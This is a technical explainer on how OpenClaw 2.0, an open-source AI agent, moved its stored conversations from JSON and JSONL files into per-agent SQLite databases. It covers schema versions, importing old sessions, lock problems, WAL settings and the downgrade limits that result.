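# OpenClaw 2.0 and the move of agent sessions from files to SQLite

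## What OpenClaw 2.0 changed about stored conversations

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers or on a rented server. It connects a large language model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, to a person's email, calendar and messaging apps, and carries out tasks in them. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 under another name. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now maintains the project and released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026. Among thousands of other changes, version 2.0 moved the agent's stored conversations from text files to SQLite databases.

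Agents typically do small jobs. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the foundation's announcement of the release, describes an agent that watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends the parent a Telegram message when homework is due or an activity needs preparation.

For this to work, the Gateway has to stay running. It is a single process that holds the connections to Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other messaging services, receives incoming messages, runs the agent and keeps its records. The browser app, the Mac app and the command line are only clients that connect to it, according to *Gateway architecture*, an undated page in OpenClaw's documentation.

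If the parent replies on Telegram to ask which day the school trip is, the Gateway has to attach that question to the right session. A session is a continuing conversation with its own identity, settings and counters. Under the defaults in OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation, all direct messages shared one session, each group chat had its own, and every run of a scheduled job started a new one. An hourly check of school email would therefore start 24 sessions a day, even if nobody sent a message.

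The transcript is the ordered record of a session's messages and tool calls (the model's requests to other programs, such as "search the inbox"). It also holds summaries that stand in for older parts of a conversation once it has grown too long for the model to process. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the Gateway uses the transcript to rebuild the model's input at each turn. If the transcript disappears, the agent has no record of the school trip unless it saved the fact in its separate memory.

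### Text files and databases

Older releases kept all this in two text formats, JSON and JSONL. JSON stores named values as plain text. For example, `{"inputTokens": 4100, "totalTokens": 5120}` records how much text a session has consumed, counted in tokens, the fragments of words that models read. A JSONL file has one piece of JSON on each line, which suits a transcript because a program can record a new message by adding a line at the end. A large JSON file is less well suited to frequent changes, because a program normally rewrites the whole file to change one counter.

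SQLite is a database engine that runs inside the program using it, so there is no separate server to install or start. It stores its tables in one ordinary file, and the program can fetch the rows it needs without reading the rest.

SQLite also offers transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. If a program adds the parent's question to the transcript and updates the session's time of last activity in one transaction, a power cut halfway through cannot leave the first change in place without the second.

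SQLite can put committed changes into a companion file, the write-ahead log (WAL), before it copies them into the main database file. The WAL has the same name as the database, with `-wal` added to the end. Anyone who copies only the main file while the Gateway is running may miss the latest messages, and the copy may still look normal. OpenClaw's *SQLite maintenance and session migration* (September 2026) warns that copying a set of database files while it is changing is unsafe.

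### One agent's directory

An installation can hold several agents, each with its own directory. For an agent with the id `main`, the places that matter are these:

```
~/.openclaw/
  agents/main/
    sessions/
      sessions.json           before 2.0: the index of sessions
      <SessionId>.jsonl       before 2.0: one transcript per session
    agent/
      openclaw-agent.sqlite   from 2.0: sessions and transcripts
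  state/
    openclaw.sqlite           state of the whole installation
```

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and files, has a copy of the early 2026 documentation that shows the old layout. The transcript file for a conversation in a Telegram topic had the topic's number added to its name. The legacy files are the `sessions.json` index and the JSONL transcripts, and a file-backed release is one that reads and writes its sessions in those files.

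OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, in its September 2026 version, gives the new location, and the paths were still the same in late October. Session records and transcripts now share one file, the agent database. The shared state database, under `state/`, holds data for the whole installation, such as approvals and plugin data. The main configuration stayed in its own file, `openclaw.json`, as the developers chose in OpenClaw's *Database-first state refactor*, the plan that shipped with the documentation of release 2026.6.9.

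The presence of `openclaw-agent.sqlite` or a `sessions/` folder in this directory does not show whether the conversations have moved to SQLite. Some file-backed releases already created the database for caches, sign-in data and memory, and OpenClaw still uses the folder for archived transcripts after the move.

The directory may also be on another computer. If the Gateway runs on a server and the parent connects to it from a Mac, the agent database is on the server, and the Mac's own `~/.openclaw` doesn't show what the Gateway is using. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* included a warning about this in October 2026.

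### The release and the date of the move

"OpenClaw 2.0" is the team's name for version v2026.8.1. They chose it because the update was so large, according to *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (Dotson, 2026). Rudolph counts 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and over 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), roughly half of all those the project had ever merged.

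OpenClaw 2.0 was also late by the project's own standards. OpenClaw had shipped 106 releases in the previous 230 days, about one every two days, and then went 48 days without one, counting from the 13 July date on the notes for the preceding stable release, v2026.7.1 (OpenClaw, 2026). Rudolph explains that the volume of work had outgrown both the software's foundation and the process for shipping it, and that the team took the extra time so that the update would not break existing installations.

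His post does not mention the move to SQLite, but the release notes, OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, describe it under "Stored Data and Backups". Pull request #98236 moves sessions and transcripts into a database for each agent. The same release also moved device records, sign-in records and meeting transcripts into SQLite. The 2.0 browser app can also list sessions from other coding agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, but according to the release notes those transcripts stay with the program that produced them.

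The move to SQLite shipped in a beta before the stable release. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Database schemas* lists it under v2026.7.2-beta.1. People who installed that beta had their sessions in SQLite weeks before the 2.0 announcement.

The first stable release to move agent sessions from files to SQLite was v2026.8.1, according to the late October version of OpenClaw's *Agent schema history*. This table lists the first stable release containing each change and names a beta only where no stable release contains it. In July the developers were still writing about a "2026.7.2 release train", but the October table lists no changes under a stable v2026.7.2, so that work apparently reached ordinary users in v2026.8.1.

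Both histories count versions of the database's schema, which is its layout: the tables it contains and the columns in each. OpenClaw gives every layout a number and records that number inside the file. Taken together, the histories give this sequence:

| Release | Where sessions live | Schema of the agent database |
|---|---|---|
| v2026.6.1 to v2026.7.1 | legacy files | 1 |
| v2026.7.35 (extended-stable) | legacy files | 1 |
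| v2026.7.2-beta.1 | agent database | 7 or 8 |
| v2026.8.1 (2.0) | agent database | 19 |
| v2026.9.5 | agent database | 21 |
| v2026.9.6 | agent database | 23 |
| v2026.9.7 | agent database | 24 |

It is unclear which beta schema 8 belongs to because the histories differ. The July version places it in the second beta, and the October version places it in the first. Both place the session move in the first beta.

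Although v2026.7.35 looks later than 7.2, it belongs to a separate channel called extended-stable and stayed on schema 1, which has no tables for sessions. A version number higher than 7.2 therefore doesn't guarantee that a release keeps its conversations in SQLite.

### What Help Net Security told users

OpenClaw 2.0 moves sessions and transcripts into SQLite, according to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on the security news site Help Net Security on 31 August 2026. Pogorelec wrote that users who want to return to a file-backed release must first restore the archived transcripts with the current command-line tool, and that sessions created after the move will not appear in the older release. She advised readers to look at what the upgrade does to their data before installing it, and to first make a verified backup, which is an archive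 that OpenClaw checks after writing it.

The project's own documentation bears her out. OpenClaw described the same restore step in September, with the same warning about newer sessions.

Pogorelec also reported two exceptions to the rule that conversations are stored in the agent database. To start faster, the 2.0 browser app keeps a limited, unencrypted snapshot of a transcript in the browser's profile, so on a shared computer some of the text is stored outside the Gateway's files. Incognito conversations, which are off by default, stay in the Gateway's working memory without the normal transcript on disk and disappear when the Gateway restarts. The model provider still receives every message.

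### Import and schema migration

Her article leaves out a second obstacle to downgrading. Even after the old transcripts are restored, an older build will not open a database whose schema is newer than the one it supports. The upgrade to 2.0 combines two different operations, both called "migration" in OpenClaw's documentation.

Import copies conversations from the legacy files, `sessions.json` and the JSONL transcripts, into the SQLite agent database. A schema migration updates the layout of an existing database, for instance by adding a table or a column, and does not read the legacy files.

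A parent who upgrades from v2026.7.1 to v2026.8.1 needs both a schema migration and an import. The migration takes the small existing database from schema 1 to schema 19, and the import moves the school-trip conversation from its text file to SQLite. Upgrading from v2026.8.1 to v2026.9.7 requires only a migration from schema 19 to schema 24, provided the first import succeeded.

According to the September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Database schemas*, schema migrations run when OpenClaw opens a database, while Doctor, the `openclaw doctor` command that checks, migrates and repairs stored state, handles import. Running `openclaw doctor --fix` performs the import and records a receipt for it in the shared state database, but starting the Gateway does not import anything. According to the maintenance documentation of the same month, a Gateway that finds a legacy session store at startup does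 not become ready and prints the Doctor command to run. If it started with an empty history instead, a user could easily think the data had been lost.

Users may never type the Doctor command themselves. Open Source For You magazine reported in September that the import can happen during the update, and OpenClaw's October schema history refers to a Doctor run at update time. According to the same history, Doctor also performs some schema migrations, so the command's name does not show whether an import or a schema migration is under way.

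The messages are a better guide. If an error mentions a "newer schema version", a newer build has already changed the database and the running build is too old for it, so running the import again will not help. If OpenClaw refuses to start and gives a `doctor --fix` command for a legacy session store, some conversations have yet to be imported from the old files. Undoing one operation does not undo the other. According to the September maintenance documentation, restoring the legacy transcripts to their original locations leaves the database on its new schema.

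## Why the session files were replaced

Before version 2.0, the Gateway changed two files for every reply to the parent. It added the new messages to the end of the transcript and updated the session's entry in `sessions.json`.

Updating the index meant rewriting all of it, so an agent with 1,000 sessions copied 999 unchanged entries every time one conversation moved on.

### An index that kept growing

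The index grew without limit, according to the notes for OpenClaw's fix #13083, an early attempt to contain it. Group chats, threads and direct messages left behind entries containing large objects. By default, the agent also ran a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed doing, and each run rewrote the whole index several times. That makes at least 96 rewrites a day, even if nobody messages the agent.

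The bot could stop working when the file exceeded 50 MB. The Gateway runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript on one main thread, and the Gateway parsed the file without interruption. It could not respond to Telegram until parsing finished, so Telegram's attempts to deliver new messages timed out.

Duplication made this worse. In *When Your Agent Slowly Eats All the Memory*, Long describes an installation with 22 skills (instructions for particular tasks), 12 scheduled jobs and frequent subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job). Every session's entry included a copy of all the skills, about 41 KB each. The copies came to 6.4 MB across 188 sessions, 118 of which belonged to subagents and scheduled jobs that had finished. The Gateway's memory use rose from 200 MB to 850 MB in half an hour, and after an hour it stopped responding. Long blames the accumulated sessions, but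 6.4 MB of copies could explain 650 MB of growth only if the Gateway held many duplicates of them in memory at once, and the post gives no evidence of that.

Fix #13083 introduced three limits. The Gateway could remove entries that had not changed for 30 days, keep only the 500 most recent, and set aside an index larger than 10 MB as a backup before writing a new one. But by default it only warned the user that a session was due for removal. The exception was sessions from scheduled jobs, which OpenClaw removed after 24 hours unless the user changed the setting.

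The parent's hourly email check creates 24 new sessions a day. Without the 24-hour limit, these would bring the index to 1,000 entries in about six weeks. With it, the index would hold about 24 of them at any time. Pruning made the file smaller, but each change still required rewriting the whole file, and keeping the Gateway fast meant deleting session records.

### Lock files and crashes

Rewriting a shared file can also lose changes when two updates overlap. Suppose a scheduled job and a Telegram reply both read `sessions.json`, then each changes its own entry and writes the whole file back. The later write contains the old version of the other entry, so the earlier change is lost. To prevent this, file-backed releases queue index updates inside the Gateway.

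Before an agent wrote to a transcript, it created a lock file whose name ended in `.jsonl.lock`, and any other run for the same session had to wait. *Session Management*, an outside guide to the old code, calls this lock "cooperative", meaning it protects the transcript only if every program checks for it.

The locks could outlast the work they protected. The notes to OpenClaw's fix #18060 describe a model call that never returned, for instance because the user's quota with the provider ran out halfway. The Gateway took the lock, waited for the model and never reached the code that released the lock. OpenClaw looked for abandoned locks by checking whether the process that owned them was still running, but here that process was the Gateway, which was running normally. The fix added a check that ran every minute and released any lock older than five minutes. The Gateway also began to clear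 old locks when it started.

To users, the agent seemed to have stopped replying. One report on release 2026.2.27, *Multi-instance session lock timeout causes slow or missing replies*, describes several Gateways in Docker containers that answered slowly or not at all. Their logs contained the error `session file locked (timeout 10000ms)`, and old lock files remained in the session folders. Switching to another model did not help because, as openclaw-lighthouse's *Multi-instance session lock timeout* explains, every model tried for that turn had to wait for the same lock. The recommended fix was to delete the lock files and restart the Gateway.

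If the Gateway crashed after writing to the transcript but before updating the index, the two files disagreed. They could also disagree without a crash. The installation that Long describes had 153 transcripts, totaling 36.4 MB, with no entry in the index, and each one produced a warning at every restart.

A crash could also leave a transcript incomplete. If the Gateway crashed while the agent was searching the inbox, the transcript contained the search request but no result. According to *Session Management*, OpenClaw repaired the transcript at the start of the next turn, either by adding an artificial error as the result or by removing the request.

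A database does not solve that last problem, because the search may take minutes and a program should not keep a transaction open that long. OpenClaw's database-first plan therefore keeps a repair function for transcripts in SQLite. A transaction can still keep the index and the transcript consistent with each other for data that has already been saved.

### The figures for proposal #58550

One proposed remedy, pull request #58550, moved only the index into SQLite and left the transcripts in JSONL. Long, in *Goodbye sessions.json, Hello SQLite*, gives its figures for an agent with 1,000 sessions. The ratios and the row for 200 updates follow from them:

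| | `sessions.json` | SQLite | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the index | about 800 ms | about 15 ms | 53 |
| One update | about 800 ms | about 5 ms | 160 |
| 200 updates in a row | 160 seconds | 1 second | 160 |
| Memory | 42 MB | about 2 MB | 21 |

Loading and updating take equally long in JSON because the program has to process the entire file either way. With SQLite, an update only has to change one row. Long puts the speedup at a factor of 50, which is accurate for loading but too low for updates.

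At two rewrites per heartbeat, 200 updates take roughly two days to accumulate, and 160 seconds of work spread over that time hardly matters. The delays become noticeable when updates come close together, such as when an agent starts ten subagents and the Gateway has to record them all. Those ten updates would take 8 seconds in JSON and 0.05 seconds in SQLite.

These figures come from a proposal and are not measurements of OpenClaw 2.0. The blogger who reported them did not give the hardware or the test method. A 42 MB file with 1,000 sessions has 42 KB per session, almost exactly the size of the skill copies in the other installation. If the test file contained the same copies, most of it was duplicated text, and removing the duplicates would also have made the JSON version much faster, although it would still have slowed with every new session.

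It is unclear whether the maintainers merged #58550, rejected it or let it lapse. The release notes for 2.0 credit a different pull request, #98236, which also moved the transcripts. OpenClaw does not appear to have published a similar benchmark for the databases it shipped, so the size of the improvement in 2.0 is unknown.

### The case for leaving transcripts in files

A good argument for moving only the index was that the transcripts did not share its main fault. The Gateway kept each transcript in a separate file and added to it without rewriting it. The technical guide *Append-Only JSONL Pattern* calls this format crash-safe, git-friendly and streamable. If the power fails while a program is adding a line, the damage is normally limited to that line. Version-control software such as Git can show which lines are new, and a program can read a long transcript line by line without loading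 all of it.

A user could search a year of conversations for "school trip" with a text editor or a one-line command, or copy one conversation to another computer as a single file. The index was also easy to edit. According to the early 2026 documentation on Hugging Face, users could safely delete entries from it because OpenClaw would recreate them when needed.

Transcripts were hard to read this way, though, because each message sat among ids, timestamps and tool output on one long line. In *How We Built the OpenClaw Session Viewer*, Coracode's developers write that they liked JSONL for reliable logging but found it "terrible for reading", and built a separate viewer. Most people would have needed a program to read old conversations anyway, and such a program can read from a database just as well. The move to SQLite therefore affected copying and editing more than reading.

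PicoClaw, another open-source agent, solved the rewriting problem without a database. It had been saving each session as a complete JSON file. In March 2026 its maintainers merged *feat(session): integrate JSONL persistence into agent loop* (is-Xiaoen, 2026), which replaced those saves with JSONL.

Keeping JSONL transcripts next to a SQLite index would have fixed the slow updates but few of the other problems. A SQLite transaction cannot include a change to a text file, so the index and the transcripts could still have been out of sync after a crash. Orphaned transcripts and lock files would also have remained possible.

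### One database or several

Putting everything into one database would remove that disagreement. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, does this. According to Nous Research's *Session Storage*, an undated page that describes version 31 of the database layout, Hermes replaced its per-session JSONL files with a single SQLite file, `state.db`, which holds the session details and all messages. A user can set up several profiles, each with its own configuration and `state.db`.

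Nous Research gives two reasons for using SQLite that bear on OpenClaw's choice. The database lets many programs read while one writes, which suits a gateway connected to several messaging services, and it can quickly search the text of every session. Hermes did not drop its files in one step either. Its layout history shows that messages were in SQLite from version 1, but some chat details moved there from a `sessions.json` file only in version 18.

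The drawback of a single file is that SQLite allows only one writer at a time in each database, so others have to wait. Nous Research's Hermes keeps trying for up to 60 seconds to save part of a transcript, after which the agent's turn fails with a locked-database error. SQLite still uses locks, but they are safer because the operating system releases them when a process dies, whereas a `.jsonl.lock` file stays on the disk until somebody removes it.

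According to OpenClaw's plan, an earlier version stored session entries and transcripts in a shared database, but that layout never shipped. The developers settled on a shared state database for the installation and a separate database for each agent.

The reason they give for using two levels is that writers to the same database have to queue. Records in the shared database, such as approvals, are small, while agents produce much larger data, including long transcripts and files. With two levels, the Gateway can look up the state of the installation in one place, and an agent's large writes do not hold up the small ones. For example, while one agent is saving the results of a long inbox search, the Gateway can still record that the parent has approved a payment for another agent.

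Because of the split, a change that involves both databases no longer fits in one ordinary transaction, and a backup has to include every agent's file as well as the shared one. The developers reduced the first problem by keeping a session and its transcript, the records that most often had to match in the old files, together in the agent database. OpenClaw's autumn 2026 documentation describes the same two levels, so the developers kept this part of the plan in the product.

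### What the developers said and what others inferred

The project does not seem to have published a single explanation of why sessions had to move out of files. In its database-first plan, the developers take that decision as already made and write that the remaining work "is not choosing SQLite" but keeping leftovers from the old storage out of the new.

The notes to #13083 attribute bot outages to whole-file rewrites and blocking reads, and the notes to #18060 describe locks that were never released. Neither set of notes proposes a database. The link between these faults and the move to SQLite is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because the rules in OpenClaw's plan address the same faults. They require developers to update single rows instead of rewriting a whole store, and they make SQLite responsible for preventing conflicts between simultaneous writes. Deleting a session also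 deletes its transcript automatically, so no part of the program can leave an orphaned transcript behind.

Another rule deals with the model call that never returned. The developers want write transactions to be short and synchronous. Synchronous JavaScript code cannot pause halfway to wait for a network reply, so an agent that follows this rule cannot hold the database's write lock while it waits for a model.

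Long explicitly presents #58550 as the fix for the swollen index in the earlier bug report. This is a commentator's reading of a proposal, so it does not establish the project's reason for 2.0. The speed figures come from the same post. Text search was one of the reasons at Nous Research, but OpenClaw's developers called transcript search "useful but not required" for the first version and asked only that the layout leave room for it. Rudolph's announcement describes a wish to share work between team members but does not connect this to the database.

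The finished product also departed from the plan on session limits. By June 2026 the developers had removed the limits on the age and number of sessions, apparently because they expected a database not to need them. A maximum number of sessions is back in OpenClaw's documentation from after the 2.0 release, along with a cleanup command that archives the oldest ones. SQLite reduced the work of updating a large history, but the history still takes up disk space.

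### The ban on reading both formats

Proposal #58550 included a fallback to JSON, but the developers ruled out any such fallback in the database-first plan. The plan lists the stages that each type of data goes through on its way into SQLite. In one stage, `dual-read`, code temporarily reads both the database and the old files. OpenClaw allows this only in Doctor.

The plan's general principle is that the running program should have one form of storage. More specifically, the developers did not want old JSON data to bring back an outdated delivery address, or old code to start writing JSONL transcripts again. They also did not want the Gateway to have its own way of converting old transcripts, separate from Doctor's.

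Falling back to the old session files would complicate deletions and edits. If the parent deleted a conversation from the database but its old transcript was still on disk, a Gateway that checked the files for anything missing from the database would restore the conversation. To prevent this, the Gateway would need a list of everything the user had deleted, and every feature that reads sessions would have to check that list. If a conversation were edited, the two copies would differ, and the Gateway would need a rule for choosing between them.

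The ban also let the developers delete a lot of code. The JSONL transcript format had gone through three versions. With a fallback, the Gateway would have had to read all three as well as the database. Under the plan, Doctor converts the old transcripts once, and the Gateway reads only the database. The developers added an automatic check that rejects new Gateway code if it writes to the old files.

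OpenClaw kept a few of the old functions for reading and saving sessions, marked them as outdated, and redirected them to SQLite. Plugins that used these functions could keep working, but tools that opened the JSONL files directly would no longer get new messages.

The ban made upgrading harder for users. According to *Session Management*, older releases converted earlier session formats automatically when the Gateway started. A 2.0 Gateway does not become ready until Doctor has imported the old sessions. If the import fails on an unattended server, the school reminders stop. A fallback would have kept the agent running in the meantime.

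The stricter design is still better for conversations. If the Gateway won't start, the user knows at once that something is wrong, whereas a Gateway that mixes two histories may run for weeks before anybody notices that a message is missing or that a deleted one has returned. The upgrade also happens only once, while fallback code would have needed testing with every later change to sessions.

The plan is harder to defend on downgrades. It required no way back to the old files, so anyone who returned to the older release because of a serious bug in 2.0 would have been without their history. The developers evidently reconsidered, because 2.0 shipped with the restore command that Pogorelec described.

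## How the databases hold and serve a conversation

An OpenClaw 2.0 installation with one agent has two main databases: `openclaw.sqlite` for the shared state and `openclaw-agent.sqlite` for the agent. Each additional agent adds one file.

The most important data are in these places, according to OpenClaw's September 2026 documentation and a later page, OpenClaw's *Database layout*:

| Data | Place |
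|---|---|
| Approvals, plugin data, registries, state of the whole installation | shared state database |
| Transcripts of meetings | shared state database |
| Sessions, conversation transcripts, memory indexes, sign-in data | agent database |
| The configuration that the user edits | `openclaw.json` |

`openclaw.json` stayed a file, so a user can correct a wrong setting with a text editor when the Gateway does not start. The shared state database also holds some "configuration state", including values that OpenClaw maintains for itself, such as the entries in its mentions inbox.

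The Gateway finds the agent databases through a list in the shared database. Each database also has a row that records its role and, for an agent database, the agent's id, so OpenClaw can detect a database that belongs to a different agent. OpenClaw's *Integrity, troubleshooting, and recovery*, an undated page from after the release, lists such mismatches among the faults that a person has to resolve.

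### From a Telegram chat to a session

When the parent asks on Telegram which day the school trip is, the Gateway has to find the right session. Each session has a key, such as `agent:main:main`, that identifies the conversation for as long as it exists, and an id that identifies one stretch of its transcript. If the parent resets the conversation, the key stays the same and points to a new id.

In OpenClaw's database-first plan, the `conversations` table stores outside addresses, each made up of the messaging service, account, chat type, other person or group, and thread. Another table links these addresses to sessions, and `session_routes` maps each key to its current session id.

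The links need their own table because one session can have several addresses. Direct messages share a session by default, so the parent's Telegram chat and their partner's WhatsApp chat can both lead to `agent:main:main`. The session therefore also records the current delivery address, which the Gateway uses to send this answer to Telegram.

Older code worked out parts of the address from the session key, for example by looking for `:group:` in it. This cannot work for a key like `agent:main:main`, which contains no address. The plan requires the Gateway to read the address from the tables instead.

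A key can also be ambiguous. An installation may store one session as `global` and another as `agent:main:global`, although both keys can refer to the same conversation. The Gateway then rejects a new message and leaves both histories unchanged, according to OpenClaw's autumn 2026 documentation.

Version v2026.8.1 has different tables from the plan. It introduced `session_nodes` and `session_windows`. A node is the lasting conversation behind a session key, and a window is one stretch of that conversation's transcript. Deleting a node also deletes its data, whereas a reset keeps the node and its record of who took part.

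The developers had planned to put facts such as the delivery address into separate columns and keep the old JSON entry only for compatibility and debugging. But according to OpenClaw's schema history, `session_nodes.entry_json` still holds the exact values in v2026.9.7, and the columns are copies for searching.

Before v2026.9.7, the JSON entry also included the saved skills, which had made the old index so large. That release moved them to a separate table, so the Gateway can list sessions without reading them. At the 41 KB per session that Long found in one installation, the Gateway reads 41 MB less text when it lists 1,000 sessions. The new table still has one copy per session, so the duplicates remain.

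### Saving the question

The Gateway adds the parent's question to the transcript before it calls the model. The same write can set a recovery marker, as OpenClaw's layout page describes. If the Gateway crashes while the model is working, it can use the marker after restarting to find the unfinished turn.

Plugins can add instructions before or after what the parent typed, so the model may receive different text. According to the same page, OpenClaw stores both versions. On later turns, it resends the version the model received. This affects cost because model providers can reuse their earlier processing of a prompt only up to the first point where the new prompt differs.

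SQLite then commits the transaction. In the design OpenClaw documented in late November 2026, the Gateway next updates its cached copies and only then notifies observers, such as an open browser app. The model's answer later enters the transcript as a new event in the same way.

### A transcript with two branches

The `transcript_events` table holds the transcript. Each event has an `id` and a `parentId`, the id of the event it follows. The events form a chain in a simple conversation, but they can also branch.

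Suppose the agent finds an old email and answers that the trip is on Thursday. The parent goes back to the question and has the agent answer again, and this time it finds the school's correction. With shortened ids, the transcript looks like this:

| Order of arrival | `id` | `parentId` | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | question about the day of the trip |
| 2 | b | a | first answer, Thursday |
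| 3 | c | a | second answer, Friday |

To rebuild the model's context, a program can start with the newest event on the active branch, c, and follow its `parentId` to a. Event a has no parent, so the search ends there. The program then reverses the order, which gives the question followed by the answer "Friday". Event b remains in the database but is not part of the context. If the program read all three rows in order of arrival, the context would contain two contradictory answers.

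Version v2026.8.1 has a table of the events on the active branch, because following thousands of links at every turn would be slow. OpenClaw derives this table from the events, so it can rebuild the table if necessary. In a long conversation, a summary event also takes the place of older messages.

Transcripts are normally append-only, so a new answer becomes a new row and leaves the earlier one unchanged. However, OpenClaw can rewrite a message or shorten a long tool result, and v2026.8.1 keeps a lasting record that a rewrite has happened.

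The Gateway usually needs even less of the transcript to display a conversation. When the parent opens the browser app, the Gateway reads only the latest part from SQLite. It loads older messages when somebody asks for them.

People who inspect the database with another program may miss messages. Since v2026.9.6, OpenClaw has compressed many events between 1 KiB and 4 MiB when doing so saves at least a tenth of their size. It stores the compressed text in the `event_zstd` column and leaves `event_json` empty. A query that reads only `event_json` will skip these events, so OpenClaw tells users to rely on its own exports.

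### What the SQLite settings protect

The plan lists four settings for connections to the shared state database: WAL, `synchronous=NORMAL`, `busy_timeout=30000` and `foreign_keys=ON`.

With WAL, programs can keep reading the database while one program writes to it. For example, the browser app can load an old conversation while the agent saves a new answer. But WAL requires every program that uses the database to run on the same computer, so SQLite's developers warn against using it on a network drive.

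SQLite regularly copies changes from the WAL to the main file, a step called a checkpoint. In June, OpenClaw's *2026.6.9 beta.1* (2026) made its periodic checkpoints passive, which means they copy as much as they can without waiting for other connections to finish.

The setting `synchronous=NORMAL` makes commits faster but gives less protection against power cuts. In WAL mode, it makes SQLite force data onto the disk at checkpoints rather than at every commit. If only the Gateway crashes, the operating system still has the committed data and can write it to the disk. If the power fails, the last few transactions may disappear, but the database remains consistent.

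The parent could then see the answer "Friday" in Telegram even though it is missing from the agent's transcript. The stricter setting, `FULL`, would make SQLite wait for the disk at every commit.

The busy timeout sets how long a connection waits if another one holds the write lock. At 30,000 milliseconds, a brief conflict does not cause an error, but a stuck writer can delay an operation for half a minute.

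Foreign keys are links that the database enforces. If a foreign key links events to sessions, SQLite rejects any event whose session does not exist, and deleting a session can automatically delete its events. SQLite ignores these rules unless a program turns them on. Checking them takes some extra work at each write.

OpenClaw's later documentation also describes WAL files, lock timeouts and automatic deletion through foreign keys. However, the 30-second timeout and the `NORMAL` level come from the plan and remain unconfirmed for v2026.8.1. The plan gives these values only for the shared state database, so the agent databases could have used different ones.

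WAL mode is a property of the file, but the other three settings apply to each connection. A user therefore cannot check OpenClaw's values for those three by opening the file in another SQLite program, which would show its own values.

WAL itself had a rare fault dating back to 2010. *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) recounts how SQLite 3.51.3 fixed it earlier that year. The fault was a data race, meaning the result depended on the exact timing of two operations. SQLite's developers had never seen it happen naturally and had to add special test code to trigger it.

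The version of SQLite depends on the copy of Node.js that runs OpenClaw. An undated entry in OpenClaw's *Release notes* says the installer sometimes needs a separate "SQLite-safe runtime" and now leaves the system's Node.js package in place on Fedora. The entry does not mention the WAL fault, so connecting the installer's behavior to that fault is only a guess.

### From schema 1 to schema 19

The plan's authors wanted to keep the schema number at 1 until the new layout shipped. By v2026.8.1, it had reached 19:

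| Schema | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 | first agent database, with caches, sign-in data and memory (#88349) |
| 2 | identity of the memory index (#104449) |
| 3 | never shipped; became part of schema 4 |
| 4 | sessions and transcripts moved into SQLite (#98236) |
| 5–6 | tracking of how and when a session's state changed (#104859) |
| 7 | session status in a form that is easy to query (#106151) |
| 8 | origin of each transcript (#106766) |
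| 9 | strict checking of data types (#108663) |
| 10 | list of events on the active branch (#108851) |
| 11 | reliable delivery, conversation addresses and heartbeat results |
| 12 | events from agents connected through the ACP protocol |
| 13 | lasting record of transcript rewrites |
| 14 | session nodes and windows |
| 15 | tables for boards and shared sessions |
| 16 | removal of old media fields from transcripts |
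| 17 | removal of an old table for leases, which are temporary claims on a resource |
| 18 | clearer identities for participants |
| 19 | clearer identities for the people who created sessions |

Schema 4 moved sessions from files to SQLite for 2.0, but later schemas added much of the structure in the message example. Schema 9 also introduced strict tables, which reject text in a column meant for numbers. SQLite normally allows this, which is a common source of mistakes.

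When users upgraded from one stable release to the next, OpenClaw applied the necessary changes from these versions in order during that single upgrade and updated the version number as it completed them.

Some migration steps cannot run while the Gateway is using the database. For schemas 18 and 19, the user has to stop the Gateway and run Doctor, unless the updater does this automatically. The shared state database has its own schema numbers and transactions, so one database can finish a migration even if the other fails.

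Schema 19 also records whether a creator is known from a user profile or only through a messaging service. The migration could not recover this information where older records lacked it, so it marked the source as unknown. An incorrect guess could have given the wrong person rights over a session.

### Why an older build refuses the database

OpenClaw writes the schema number to the `user_version` field in the SQLite file's header and to a row in the `schema_meta` table, according to an undated, post-release version of OpenClaw's *Versioning contract*. That row also records which OpenClaw build last wrote the schema information.

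When a build opens a database, it compares the file's schema version with the highest version it supports. If the file's version is higher, the build reports the "newer schema version" error. Migrations only upgrade the schema, so v2026.8.1 has no instructions for turning schema 24 back into 19.

The older build might be able to read some of the tables, but this would be risky. Schema 20, for example, added an option to move old transcript events from the database into compressed archive files. A build that supports only schema 19 would find no event rows for those sessions and treat their transcripts as empty.

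Changing the number by hand would not solve this, because the compressed events from v2026.9.6 would remain and an older build still could not read them.

A Gateway exits with status 78 if it finds a database schema newer than the one it supports. On Linux, the service that OpenClaw creates does not keep restarting the Gateway after this exit code. On a Mac, OpenClaw pauses the background service. Without these measures, the computer could repeat the same failed start indefinitely.

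In July, OpenClaw wrote that the Gateway checked all registered databases before starting. By late November, according to OpenClaw, it checked only the configured agents and could refuse an incompatible secondary agent's sessions while the other agents kept working. An incompatible shared state database still prevented the whole Gateway from starting.

OpenClaw can add a table that older builds will ignore, or a simple column that may remain empty, without changing the schema number. According to OpenClaw's September documentation, the database stayed on schema 19 when it gained a column to record which pending messages the agent had processed.

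Two databases with schema 19 can have slightly different layouts. OpenClaw also checks their actual tables, columns and indexes, and can repair some differences without a full migration.

### The cost of synchronous access

On 26 September 2026, within four weeks of the release, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, posted on X that "using sync db" was the biggest design mistake he had made in the move to SQLite. The wording comes from the headline of ClawBeat's *Biggest design mistake I made when we moved OpenClaw to SQLite* (2026), which links to his post. ClawBeat's analysis is machine-generated and gives no measurements.

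"Sync" means synchronous. The developers had chosen `node:sqlite`, the SQLite module built into Node.js. When JavaScript code reads data through this module, it stops until SQLite returns the data. A read on the Gateway's main thread therefore delays all other work there, just as parsing the old index did.

Suppose the parent opens three long conversations in the browser app and the Gateway takes 200 milliseconds to read each one. The Gateway is then busy for 600 milliseconds, and a Telegram message for another agent that arrives during that time has to wait. Separate agent databases do not help, because all the agents share one main thread.

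Waiting for a lock could be much worse. If another process held the lock, a synchronous write on the main thread could freeze the Gateway for up to 30 seconds, the planned timeout.

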